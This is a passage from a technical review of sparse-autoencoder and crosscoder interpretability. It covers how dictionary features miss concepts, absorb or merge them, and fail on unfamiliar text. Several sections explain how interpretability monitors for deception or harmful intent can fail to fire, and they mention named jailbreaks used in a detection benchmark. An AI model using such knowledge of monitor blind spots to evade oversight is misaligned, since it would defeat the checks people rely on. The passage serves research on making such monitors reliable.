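The features that passed show in some detail what chat training adds. Some fire when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks for a summary or asks the model about its feelings. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One fired strongly on a question about building a bomb but not at all on a hostile remark about French people, and another did the opposite. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

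Raising the refusal features also changed the model's output. The researchers asked Gemma how to make cheese. It first declined on safety grounds when they raised the feature for harmful instructions, and first warned about stereotypes when they raised the feature for stereotypes. In both cases it then talked about cheese.

The crosscoders still missed much of what distinguishes a chat model from its base model, so an analyst who studied only their features would overlook it too. Minder and colleagues put base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how much its predictions changed. Adding the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder captured removed 59 per cent of that change over whole answers and 78 per cent over the opening tokens. But over whole answers, adding the chat model's reconstruction error instead removed slightly more.

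### Old directions or new ones?

The 134 chat-only features are compatible with feature drift. A crosscoder compares the two models on the same tokens, so an old direction that the chat model uses in new places can also appear as a chat-only feature. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature that had nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, as we would expect if features drift.

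In the BatchTopK crosscoder, however, none of the chat-only features had such a close match among the base-only or shared ones. This suggests that some of them may be new directions, but the crosscoder may have missed the base model's use of a direction or split it between several features. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't tell a new concept from an old one whose triggers have changed. A more direct test would be to search for text on which the base model uses each chat-only direction.

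There may also be more than 134 such features. Crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the loss more than one that reduces it by 1 in the chat model alone. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) countered this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, their version found more of the 102 that belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

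They also compared two unrelated chat models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. With their crosscoder, they found several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder produced only one broad feature, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

But this crosscoder still lacked good features for some important behaviours, even though half of its training data was chatbot conversations. Jiralerspong and Bricken had separately computed directions in Llama for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination. Among the crosscoder's 131,072 features, the closest match to any of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.38. They could still use a weighted average of the best-matching shared features to translate the sycophancy direction into one that made Qwen sycophantic. The crosscoder had captured enough of the concept for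 this to work, but an analyst looking for a single "sycophancy" feature would not have found a good one.

Standard crosscoders also often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one specific behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several types of crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found features that affected the new behaviour in only four of the models, while a version designed to pick up differences between models found them in all ten. A hidden danger could well come from narrow fine-tuning, so finding nothing with a standard crosscoder is not very reassuring.

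There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Galichin and colleagues cite work that found a direction in base models that makes them backtrack, and found that reasoning training amplifies it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title, but it trained its dictionaries on about 430,000 sentences written by reasoning models, so it does not test whether a base model's dictionary carries over. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature that fires on reasoning text may be responding only to words typical of such text. If so, the feature could carry over perfectly to a new model without representing reasoning in either model.

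## Does a feature keep its meaning on unfamiliar text?

A labelled feature can mislead an analyst in two ways. It can fire where its concept is absent, or stay silent where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is reliably present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature reliably fires on text that matches its label. (Medical statisticians use "specificity" a little differently, for the share of healthy people who test negative.)

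Suppose that 1,000 texts in a million contain deception, and that a feature labelled "deception" fires on 500 of them and on nothing else. Checking only the texts where it fires will reveal no mistakes, even though the feature misses half of the deceptive texts. High specificity is enough if an analyst only wants to know whether the texts it fires on are deceptive, but concluding that a text contains no deception because the feature didn't fire requires high sensitivity on the new kind of text.

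Specificity is easier to measure, because only the texts on which the feature fires need checking. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade how well a feature's label fit these texts, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). For the four features they tested this way, strong activations scored very well and weak ones scored worse. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers expect very weak activations to mean little, and have seen that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without much harm to reconstruction. But a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form may produce only a faint activation, so rounding could reduce sensitivity just where a safety monitor needs it.

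Sensitivity was harder to check, because it is difficult to produce unbiased text about a concept and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. The only check used Wikipedia sentences about the bridge.

### How often features stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided both problems by not using feature labels. They gave a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fired and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. If the snippets are all about watermelons, the new texts will be too, and nobody has to decide whether "watermelon" is the right description.

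They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A good label score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature detects its concept.

The texts might have failed to activate a feature because the language model wrote poor examples. To check this, people judged 62 of them without knowing which texts had failed. The raters found 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. Snippets that did activate the feature got that rating 83 per cent of the time.

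Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so an average feature in the larger ones missed about one text in seven. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared. If researchers enlarge a dictionary to cover rare concepts, the extra features may therefore be less reliable.

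These figures probably overstate how well features keep their meaning. The test covers only features that fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fire when their examples are cut to about 20 tokens. Of the 10,000 features sampled from the large dictionary, 2,061 met both conditions. The new texts were also close imitations of familiar ones, so they count as new instances, the easiest grade in the novelty table.

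Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases instead, which keep a text's meaning but change its wording. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 using TopK, which fixes how many features can fire at once. As they increased the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised the number that could fire along with it, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

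To separate the effect of dictionary size from that of the limit on active features, they trained dictionaries of three sizes with three limits each. Size alone made almost no difference. Raising the limit from 32 features to 128 reduced rare-feature sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497 but improved reconstruction. With a higher limit, many features have scores close to the cutoff, and a slight change of wording can push one below a competing feature. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out on 94 per cent of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on 0.6 per cent. The problem is partly fixable, since an extra training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above competing ones raised rare-feature sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

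Tian and colleagues found the opposite for average sensitivity, which rose when more features could fire. The two studies used different models and different tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. Neither study covers very rare concepts. The GPT-2 study counts a feature as "rare" if it fires on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, and its averages exclude anything rarer for lack of data.

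A paraphrase is also a fair test only for features that should survive a change of words, such as a feature for a grammatical contrast. A feature for a particular word need not survive one, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

### Exceptions that a label does not show

Some misses are systematic. When one concept is a special case of another, training can favour a general feature that doesn't fire when the specific one does. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption.

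The usual example is a feature for words that start with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and the word "snake" gives the activation $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. A dictionary with one feature along each vector reconstructs this activation perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$.

The dictionary can lower its loss by making "snake" an exception to the "starts with S" feature. To do this, the second feature points along $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ instead, and the first feature gets the encoder row $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ with a threshold of zero. The first feature still fires at full strength on "sofa", but on "snake" it computes $1-1=0$ and does not fire. The second feature reconstructs the whole "snake" activation alone, so reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty on "snake" falls to $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$.

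This is the same arithmetic that favoured merging two concepts that always occur together, but here the general concept also occurs without the specific one, so it keeps its own entry. The entry looks sound because everything it fires on starts with S. An analyst who labels it from those examples can't notice that it misses "snake", because the examples include only texts on which it fires.

If the general concept were deception instead of "starts with S", and the specific one were insider trading instead of "snake", the "deception" feature would not activate on a case of insider trading that the model itself represents as deceptive. Somebody who monitored only that feature would miss the case. Absorption is less of a problem for the claim about new situations, because a specific concept has to be common enough in the dictionary data to get its own entry before it can absorb anything. A wholly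 new kind of deception has no such entry, so the general feature should still activate on it. The general feature is less reliable on new cases that resemble an absorbed one. For example, an input at $\mathbf{u}+0.7\mathbf{v}$ activates it at only 0.3.

Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to prevent absorption. Their loss includes the reconstruction error of a small group of features alone, then of a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest group in the example contains only "starts with S". If that feature doesn't fire on "snake", the group's squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The increase in error from not firing is larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty, about $0.59\lambda$, unless $\lambda$ is above 1.7.

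Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that this modest change seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption. But it doesn't fix low sensitivity in general. Tian and colleagues saw sensitivity fall with size in seven types of dictionary, including Matryoshka dictionaries.

### One unit, several meanings

Labels also go wrong in the other direction, when a feature fires on something the label doesn't mention. This problem is older than sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes it in BERT, an early language model from Google. Researchers would interpret a neuron by reading the sentences that activated it most strongly, but the meaning they found depended on which dataset they searched. Neuron 221, for example, seemed to have a different meaning in each of three datasets. The same thing happened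 with linear combinations of neurons, which matters here because a feature's encoder also computes one.

The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English sentences. As a simplified example of how a narrow dataset could contribute, suppose a unit computes $0.6b + 0.8p$, where $b$ is the strength of "bridge" in a sentence and $p$ is the strength of "poetry". In a collection of engineering reports, $p$ is always close to zero, so the sentences that activate the unit most are all about bridges. In a collection of verse, $b$ is nearly always zero, so the top sentences are all poetry. A label based on either collection would fit that collection but fail on the other.

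The paper therefore distinguishes directions that have one meaning everywhere from directions that have a consistent meaning only within a dataset. A dictionary should produce more of the first kind than neurons do, because it is designed to separate mixed concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features scored as more specific than neurons, but that grading used text and a dictionary from one source. The GPT-2 feature that fired on islands in web text and on indentation in computer code has the same problem as neuron 221. Searching several different kinds of dataset before writing a label would catch some of these cases, but only for the kinds of text that somebody thought to include.

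### Trying to break a label

A stricter approach is to search for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* searched for them among features that supposedly represent reasoning, using dictionaries for six models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, it selected the 100 features whose strength differed most between worked solutions and ordinary text from the Pile. Earlier studies had found their "reasoning features" in much the same way.

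They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature. In every combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded, counting small effects. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 per cent showed a large effect.

The other features depended on more than a few tokens, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for counterexamples to 248 of them. It guessed what each feature detected and wrote text without reasoning that might activate it. It also rewrote the reasoning examples that activated the feature most, trying to keep their meaning without activating the feature. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum strength on reasoning text. A rewritten example counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. None of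 the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

The paper gives a mathematical reason why sparse dictionaries might favour such cues. Suppose a recurring cue in reasoning text, such as the word "wait", always shifts the activation along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies so much that its contribution spreads over many other directions. Even if the dictionary has a perfect entry for every direction, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each strength and sets any strength below that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a cue of strength 1 keeps a strength of 0.9. If the reasoning part has about the same total size but is spread over 900 directions, each of its strengths is typically about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1. The paper's theorem implies that on average at most 0.3 per cent of the reasoning part's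 squared length remains.

So the features may detect something reliably and only be mislabeled. A monitor that relied on the labels would still fail on reasoning written in an unusual style, and a monitor for deception could fail the same way if examples of deception share a vocabulary.

The fact that none of the 248 features passed is limited evidence, because few labels for anything as broad as reasoning would hold up through as many as ten rounds of deliberate searching for counterexamples. A handful of contrived exceptions also doesn't show how often a feature fails in ordinary use. Running the same test on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes would provide a useful comparison. The test texts were only 64 tokens long, which is short for a chain of reasoning. The researchers also say that reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case no single feature should pass.

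*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that comparing thousands of features with a concept will produce many matches by chance. If each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a match, a dictionary of 131,072 features will produce about 131 false matches. The best protection is to test the chosen feature on data that wasn't used to choose it, preferably data of a different kind.

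### Can the question be answered?

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran this kind of test on answerability, which is whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. The concept is easy to define but looks different across domains. Their dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, had 131,000 features, and were trained for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to look for the single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. For comparison, they fitted ordinary probes to the raw activations.

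They then applied both to other datasets. One had similar questions from a different source, and another had yes-or-no questions. In a third, each question required working out a result from the values of some variables, which was impossible if one variable had no value. The last had questions about the age of an actor, who was either a celebrity or a made-up person.

On SQuAD the best features were right about 80 per cent of the time and the probes about 90 per cent. Elsewhere the results varied widely. In the later of the two layers, several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few of the features matched the probe on the similar questions, and some did well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. Results on the yes-or-no questions were poor. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the features ranged from almost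 random to better than the probes.

In the earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. This is a different failure from a dictionary that lacks the right features. To find the features it does have, an analyst needs labelled examples from the new domain, and for an unforeseen situation there are none.

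Larger groups of features improved accuracy only on SQuAD, even though a group might cover a concept that no single feature covers. On the other datasets, they did no better than the best single feature, and in some cases they did worse. Each added feature gave the classifier another chance to learn something specific to SQuAD.

Heindrich and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one family of models with simple search methods. Answerability may also be an unusually hard case. They cite earlier work in which feature-based classifiers for detecting text about biological weapons transferred well to other languages in some settings, though they describe that task as mostly a matter of vocabulary. They also cite a 2024 comparison in which features had an advantage over ordinary probes when training data were very scarce or corrupted. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up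 by the researchers who made that comparison, describes its results as "substantially more negative" and reports that probes built on features did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

The most important comparison came from Smith and colleagues, because their team had built Gemma Scope and had reason to want dictionaries to succeed. They wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that reads only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that reads thousands of raw numbers.

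They kept the training and test material well apart, as the table shows.

| Material | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Requests that only sound toxic, and an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", two role-play prompts, a string of adversarial text | "Evil confidant" and a jailbreak by the hacker Pliny |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |

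The last row makes the test demanding. A request to count the words in a bomb recipe contains dangerous words but no harmful intent, so a feature that only detects such words would give a false alarm. The test used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones, and the model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar set. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fitted that data and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Testing only on the held-out examples would have missed this weakness.

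Smith and colleagues suspected that the problem was the dictionaries' training data. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text laid out as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. Training new dictionaries on real conversations helped, and so did training the old ones a little further on conversations, which took less compute. This agrees with the refusal experiment, but the improvement closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.

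They also added the requests from the probe's training set to the dictionary data, in some runs several times over, but this made no significant difference. This matters for the dispute about sampling because it suggests that missing examples don't fully explain the remaining gap. A dictionary can be trained on the relevant kind of input and still not form a feature that tracks the concept.

Features did help the researchers find flaws in the data. The harmful and harmless requests differed in accidental ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the researchers removed these differences before the comparison. This also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the brackets, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the dictionaries. The researchers think they could have found the same flaws without features, given more time. After these results and similar ones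 from other groups, the team gave fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, but still expected SAEs to help with exploring failures that nobody understands.

### What the probe found

The ordinary probe's success shows that the activations contain a direction that separates requests with harmful intent from harmless ones, even under new jailbreaks. The dictionary, trained on the same layer, either split that direction among several features or failed to capture it.

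A small example shows how splitting could produce this pattern. Suppose every harmful request shifts the activation along a shared direction $\mathbf{g}$, and each kind of request, such as weapons or fraud, adds its own direction $\mathbf{h}_j$, so a request of kind $j$ gives $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{h}_j$. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary could describe $n$ kinds with $n+1$ features, one for harm in general and one for each kind, and the penalty on each request would be $2\lambda$. Or it could use $n$ features, each along a sum $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{h}_j$, and the penalty would be $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. The second dictionary is smaller and has a lower loss, but it has no feature for harm in general.

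If each encoder row has length 1 and points along its feature's direction, the row gives 1.41 on its own kind of request and 0.71 on every other kind. The thresholds must be above 0.71 to keep the features from firing on one another's requests. A new kind of harmful request also gives 0.71, so no feature fires. A probe fitted to many kinds of request will point mostly along $\mathbf{g}$, the only part those requests share, so it will give about the same reading on the new kind as on the old ones.

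In this example, the harm in the new request ends up entirely in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted an ordinary probe to the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar set. The reconstruction as a whole is therefore missing information about harmful intent, so picking the wrong 20 features can't be the only cause of the loss. Extra conversations would also help only partly if the dictionary mainly learned more kinds of request from them and not what those requests have in common, but this is a guess about the cause that the experiment doesn't test.

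The dictionary may instead be working as intended, as with other missing entries. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the probe may add up many separate concepts that happen to give the right answer. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. The causal tests on refusal showed that the model uses the refusal direction, but this comparison tested only detection.

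Probes do not always generalize either. The answerability probes did badly on the celebrities, even though refitting them on different samples of SQuAD gave almost identical probes, which looks like a sign of a real and stable concept.

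## Can a new situation be read as a new combination of known features?

The tests described so far changed a text's wording, subject or disguise. A text can also be new because familiar concepts occur together in it for the first time, as when the bridge is mentioned in the comments of a payroll program. The defenders' counting argument works only if features still fire correctly in such combinations.

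To define this kind of novelty exactly, let the model's concepts have directions $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_N$, and let each activation be their weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = z_1\mathbf{u}_1 + z_2\mathbf{u}_2 + \dots + z_N\mathbf{u}_N$$

The strength $z_j$ is zero when concept $j$ is absent. The concepts with strengths above zero form the active set. In a compositional shift, every test input has an active set that never occurs in the dictionary data, but each concept in that set occurs there in some other set.

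### A pair that both features miss

A model with two-number activations might represent three concepts, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The dictionary's training data contain A with B and B with C, always at equal strength, but never A with C. A dictionary can describe these data with one feature for each concept, or with two merged features, one along (0.5, 0.866) for A with B and one along (−1, 0) for B with C. The table compares the two dictionaries when each concept has strength 1.

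| Input | Activation | One feature per concept | Merged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | (0.5, 0.866) | A and B fire, penalty $2\lambda$ | First feature fires, penalty $\lambda$ |
| B with C | (−1, 0) | B and C fire, penalty $2\lambda$ | Second feature fires, penalty $\lambda$ |
| A with C (withheld) | (0.5, −0.866) | A and C fire, penalty $2\lambda$ | Neither fires |

Both dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly, but the merged one has half the sparsity penalty, so training favours it. If its encoder rows equal its directions and its thresholds are zero, both features have pre-activations of −0.5 on the withheld pair, which the ReLU sets to zero. The analyst then sees no active features, even though the model represents A and C at full strength. The analyst could at least notice the failure from the reconstruction error, which would contain the whole activation.

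The dictionary with one feature per concept handles the new pair correctly. If strengths can't be negative, it can rebuild (0.5, −0.866) only by giving A and C a strength of $1+t$ and B a strength of $t$. The penalty is lowest at $t=0$, which leaves only A and C active. Even a one-pass encoder with rows along the three true directions would fire A and C at 0.5 each and leave B at zero. The merged dictionary fails here because of its directions, so a better encoder would not help.

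This example depends on the ban on negative strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so A and C together give the same activation as "minus B", which would describe it with one feature instead of two if negative strengths were allowed.

### Solving afresh for each input

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. Each concept had a random direction, and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were concepts. Only a few concepts, usually ten, were active at a time, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

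The researchers chose one concept as the target. In the training data, it occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the second half. Inputs without the target could contain any of the others. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the feature strengths whether the target's strength was above 0.5. The classifier could do well in training by relying on concepts from the first half, but this shortcut would fail in the test.

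They compared several kinds of SAE with FISTA, an older algorithm that solves a separate problem for each activation:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_F}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-a_1\mathbf{d}_1-\dots-a_F\mathbf{d}_F\|^2+\lambda\,(|a_1|+\dots+|a_F|)$$

FISTA starts with every strength at zero. It then computes the part of the activation that is still unexplained and raises or lowers each strength according to how well that feature's direction matches this remainder. Next, it shrinks all the strengths slightly and sets the smallest to zero. It repeats these steps a hundred times or more.

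The repetition helps when directions overlap. If one feature accounts for part of an activation, the evidence for an overlapping feature falls in the next round. A standard SAE encoder can't make this correction because it computes all its scores at once. In the example with A and C, a non-negative version of FISTA would raise both strengths partway in the first round and bring them close to 1 in later rounds.

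Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate that when a layer represents a million concepts, with 100 active at once, an iterative method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical layer has about 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two estimates, though the estimates leave out constant factors.

When the researchers gave FISTA the true directions, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. The estimated strengths correlated at 0.83 or higher with the true ones. New combinations are therefore readable in principle, at least when activations are sums of concept directions, but nobody has the true directions for a language model.

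In a more realistic version, the researchers learned the dictionary by alternately estimating the strengths with FISTA and updating the directions to fit them. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on withheld combinations, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the raw activations. SAE feature strengths gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

The probe detected harmful intent in unfamiliar requests, but its errors qualify this result. A probe adds up everything in the activation that lies along its direction, including contributions from other concepts. It can learn to offset contributions from the concepts that usually appear with its target, but when the target appears with new concepts, they contribute different amounts and the learned offset can be wrong.

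### Wrong directions

SAEs could fail this test because their encoders are too simple or because their dictionaries are wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most types of SAE, the correlation with the true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. The method that learned its own dictionary with FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. Changing the sparsity penalty by a factor of more than a thousand made little difference, so the choice of penalty does not explain the gap.

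The exception was the TopK SAE, which did nearly as well as FISTA when there were few concepts but lost this advantage when there were more.

| | 100 concepts | 5,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to true directions, dictionary learned with FISTA | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity to true directions, TopK SAE | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Share of the TopK SAE's active features that were correct | 49% | 3% |

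When there were 5,000 concepts and ten were active at a time, an ordinary ReLU SAE fired about 120 features per input, and roughly one of them was right.

The encoder still accounts for some of the problem. In parts of the appendix, replacing it improved results, especially on withheld combinations. But the main conclusion agrees with Engels and colleagues, who found that a stronger encoder also helped little in real dictionaries.

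The effect of scale is less certain than it appears in the table. The experiments that varied the number of concepts kept the training set at 5,000 examples. With 10,000 concepts and ten active per example, each concept occurred only about five times, which is very little data for learning its direction. Real dictionaries are trained on billions of activations, though they also have to represent many more concepts.

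With 100 concepts, going from 100 examples to 1,000 raised the FISTA method's correlation with the true strengths from about 0.5 to 0.98. SAEs in the same test levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 or got worse, even with 100,000 examples. The researchers did not repeat this test with thousands of concepts, so it's unclear how much of the failure at that scale is due to lack of data.

### The missing test on natural text

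Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers built on their dictionary averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, against 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent for the raw activations. The order matches the synthetic results, but the differences are small and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

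These datasets can't measure compositional generalisation. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. This is a serious gap in the defenders' case, because the evidence that new combinations are readable comes from synthetic data, where the experimenters designed the activations to be additive.

A benchmark of this kind could start with two concepts that people can label reliably, such as bridges and payroll software. Researchers would remove every text containing both from the dictionary's training data, keep plenty of texts about each one separately, and retrain the dictionary. They would then check whether both features fire on the removed texts and stay silent on unrelated ones. The model's own training data could still include the pair, because the test concerns only the dictionary. Finding every text to remove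 among billions of tokens would be hard, and even a few left in would mean the combination was not new to the dictionary.

### What the data must contain

Mathematicians have studied when a sample of sums determines the directions behind it. The answer can only be unique up to the order and scale of the directions, because reordering the features or doubling a direction while halving its strength changes nothing in the sum. The main conditions are:

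1. Each activation is a weighted sum of at most $k$ concept directions.
2. Two different descriptions with at most $k$ concepts each never give the same activation. This holds if no direction in any group of $2k$ is a weighted sum of the others.
3. The sample contains enough different combinations, with enough variation in the strengths.
4. The learning method finds the best sparse dictionary for the sample.

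Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, under the first two conditions, a suitable sample of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ activations is enough to determine all $N$ directions. For 1,000 concepts with ten active at a time, that is about $7\times10^{47}$ activations, far more than the number of possible combinations. A guarantee that needed so many examples would be useless to defenders, who want to avoid sampling every combination.

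But a smaller number can be enough. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, showed that some or all of the directions can be recovered from a polynomial number of distinct combinations, even when the data are noisy. A polynomial number grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, much more slowly than the number of all possible combinations. In principle, a dictionary learned from a small fraction of the combinations can therefore be correct for the rest.

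Suppose activations have more than two dimensions. If the strengths of A and B vary independently, the activations that contain both spread out over a plane. Those that contain B and C spread out over another plane, and the direction of B could be found where the two planes meet. To find A the same way, the sample also needs A with some other concept, such as D, but it doesn't need A with C.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a similar argument to prove that even a dictionary with too few entries can recover the most common concepts. The theorem requires that whenever one concept is present, any other given concept has at least some fixed chance of being absent. It also requires the concepts' strengths to vary. The merged-features example breaks both conditions, because A never occurs without B and their strengths are always equal. If the strengths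 varied independently, the two merged features could not rebuild an activation with much more of A than of B.

To illustrate the pressure against merging, they describe a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save effort until the person had to describe a tree somewhere else. The person would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have taken less effort.

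A bridge in a payroll program is therefore a fairly easy case. The dictionary's training data contain bridges and payroll in many other contexts, so each should have its own feature. Concepts that nearly always appear together are riskier. If almost all the text about AI systems deceiving their developers were fiction, a dictionary could merge this kind of deception with storytelling in a single feature. That feature might then respond only weakly to a real case in a server log.

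The first condition also needs evidence. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum was close to the representation of a picture containing both. Ten further examples supported the result, which did not hold when the pictures' pixels were added instead. This is encouraging, but a few simple scenes can't establish that a language model adds concepts in the same way. Klindt and colleagues list performance on inputs unlike the training data as an open question.

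### Merged features in trained dictionaries

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. If small SAEs recover the most common concepts, their features should reappear in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had close matches in all five larger sizes.

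They also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. So some features persist when the sample changes, but many depend on it. The theory predicts this, since it guarantees recovery only for concepts that are common compared with all the concepts too rare to fit in the dictionary.

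Some features in the smaller dictionaries clearly merged several subjects. One fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction by combining several features from the largest dictionary, which had separate features for these subjects. They call such mixtures "molecules" and expect them to break up into single concepts as dictionaries grow. But they used the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for the true concepts, and those features could also be mixtures.

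Merging can also appear and then disappear as dictionary size increases. A dictionary with 512 features had a feature for words starting with "a", which fired on 88 to 100 per cent of the words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, while a separate feature mixed "ab" with the general concept. Recovery of the general concept improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the researchers let more features fire at once in the smaller dictionaries, so too strict a limit may have caused it.

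Larger dictionaries therefore recovered these concepts better, although Tian and colleagues found that features' average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Both results can hold because Peng and colleagues chose the best feature for each concept in a known set, while Tian and colleagues averaged over many features, including those for narrow concepts.

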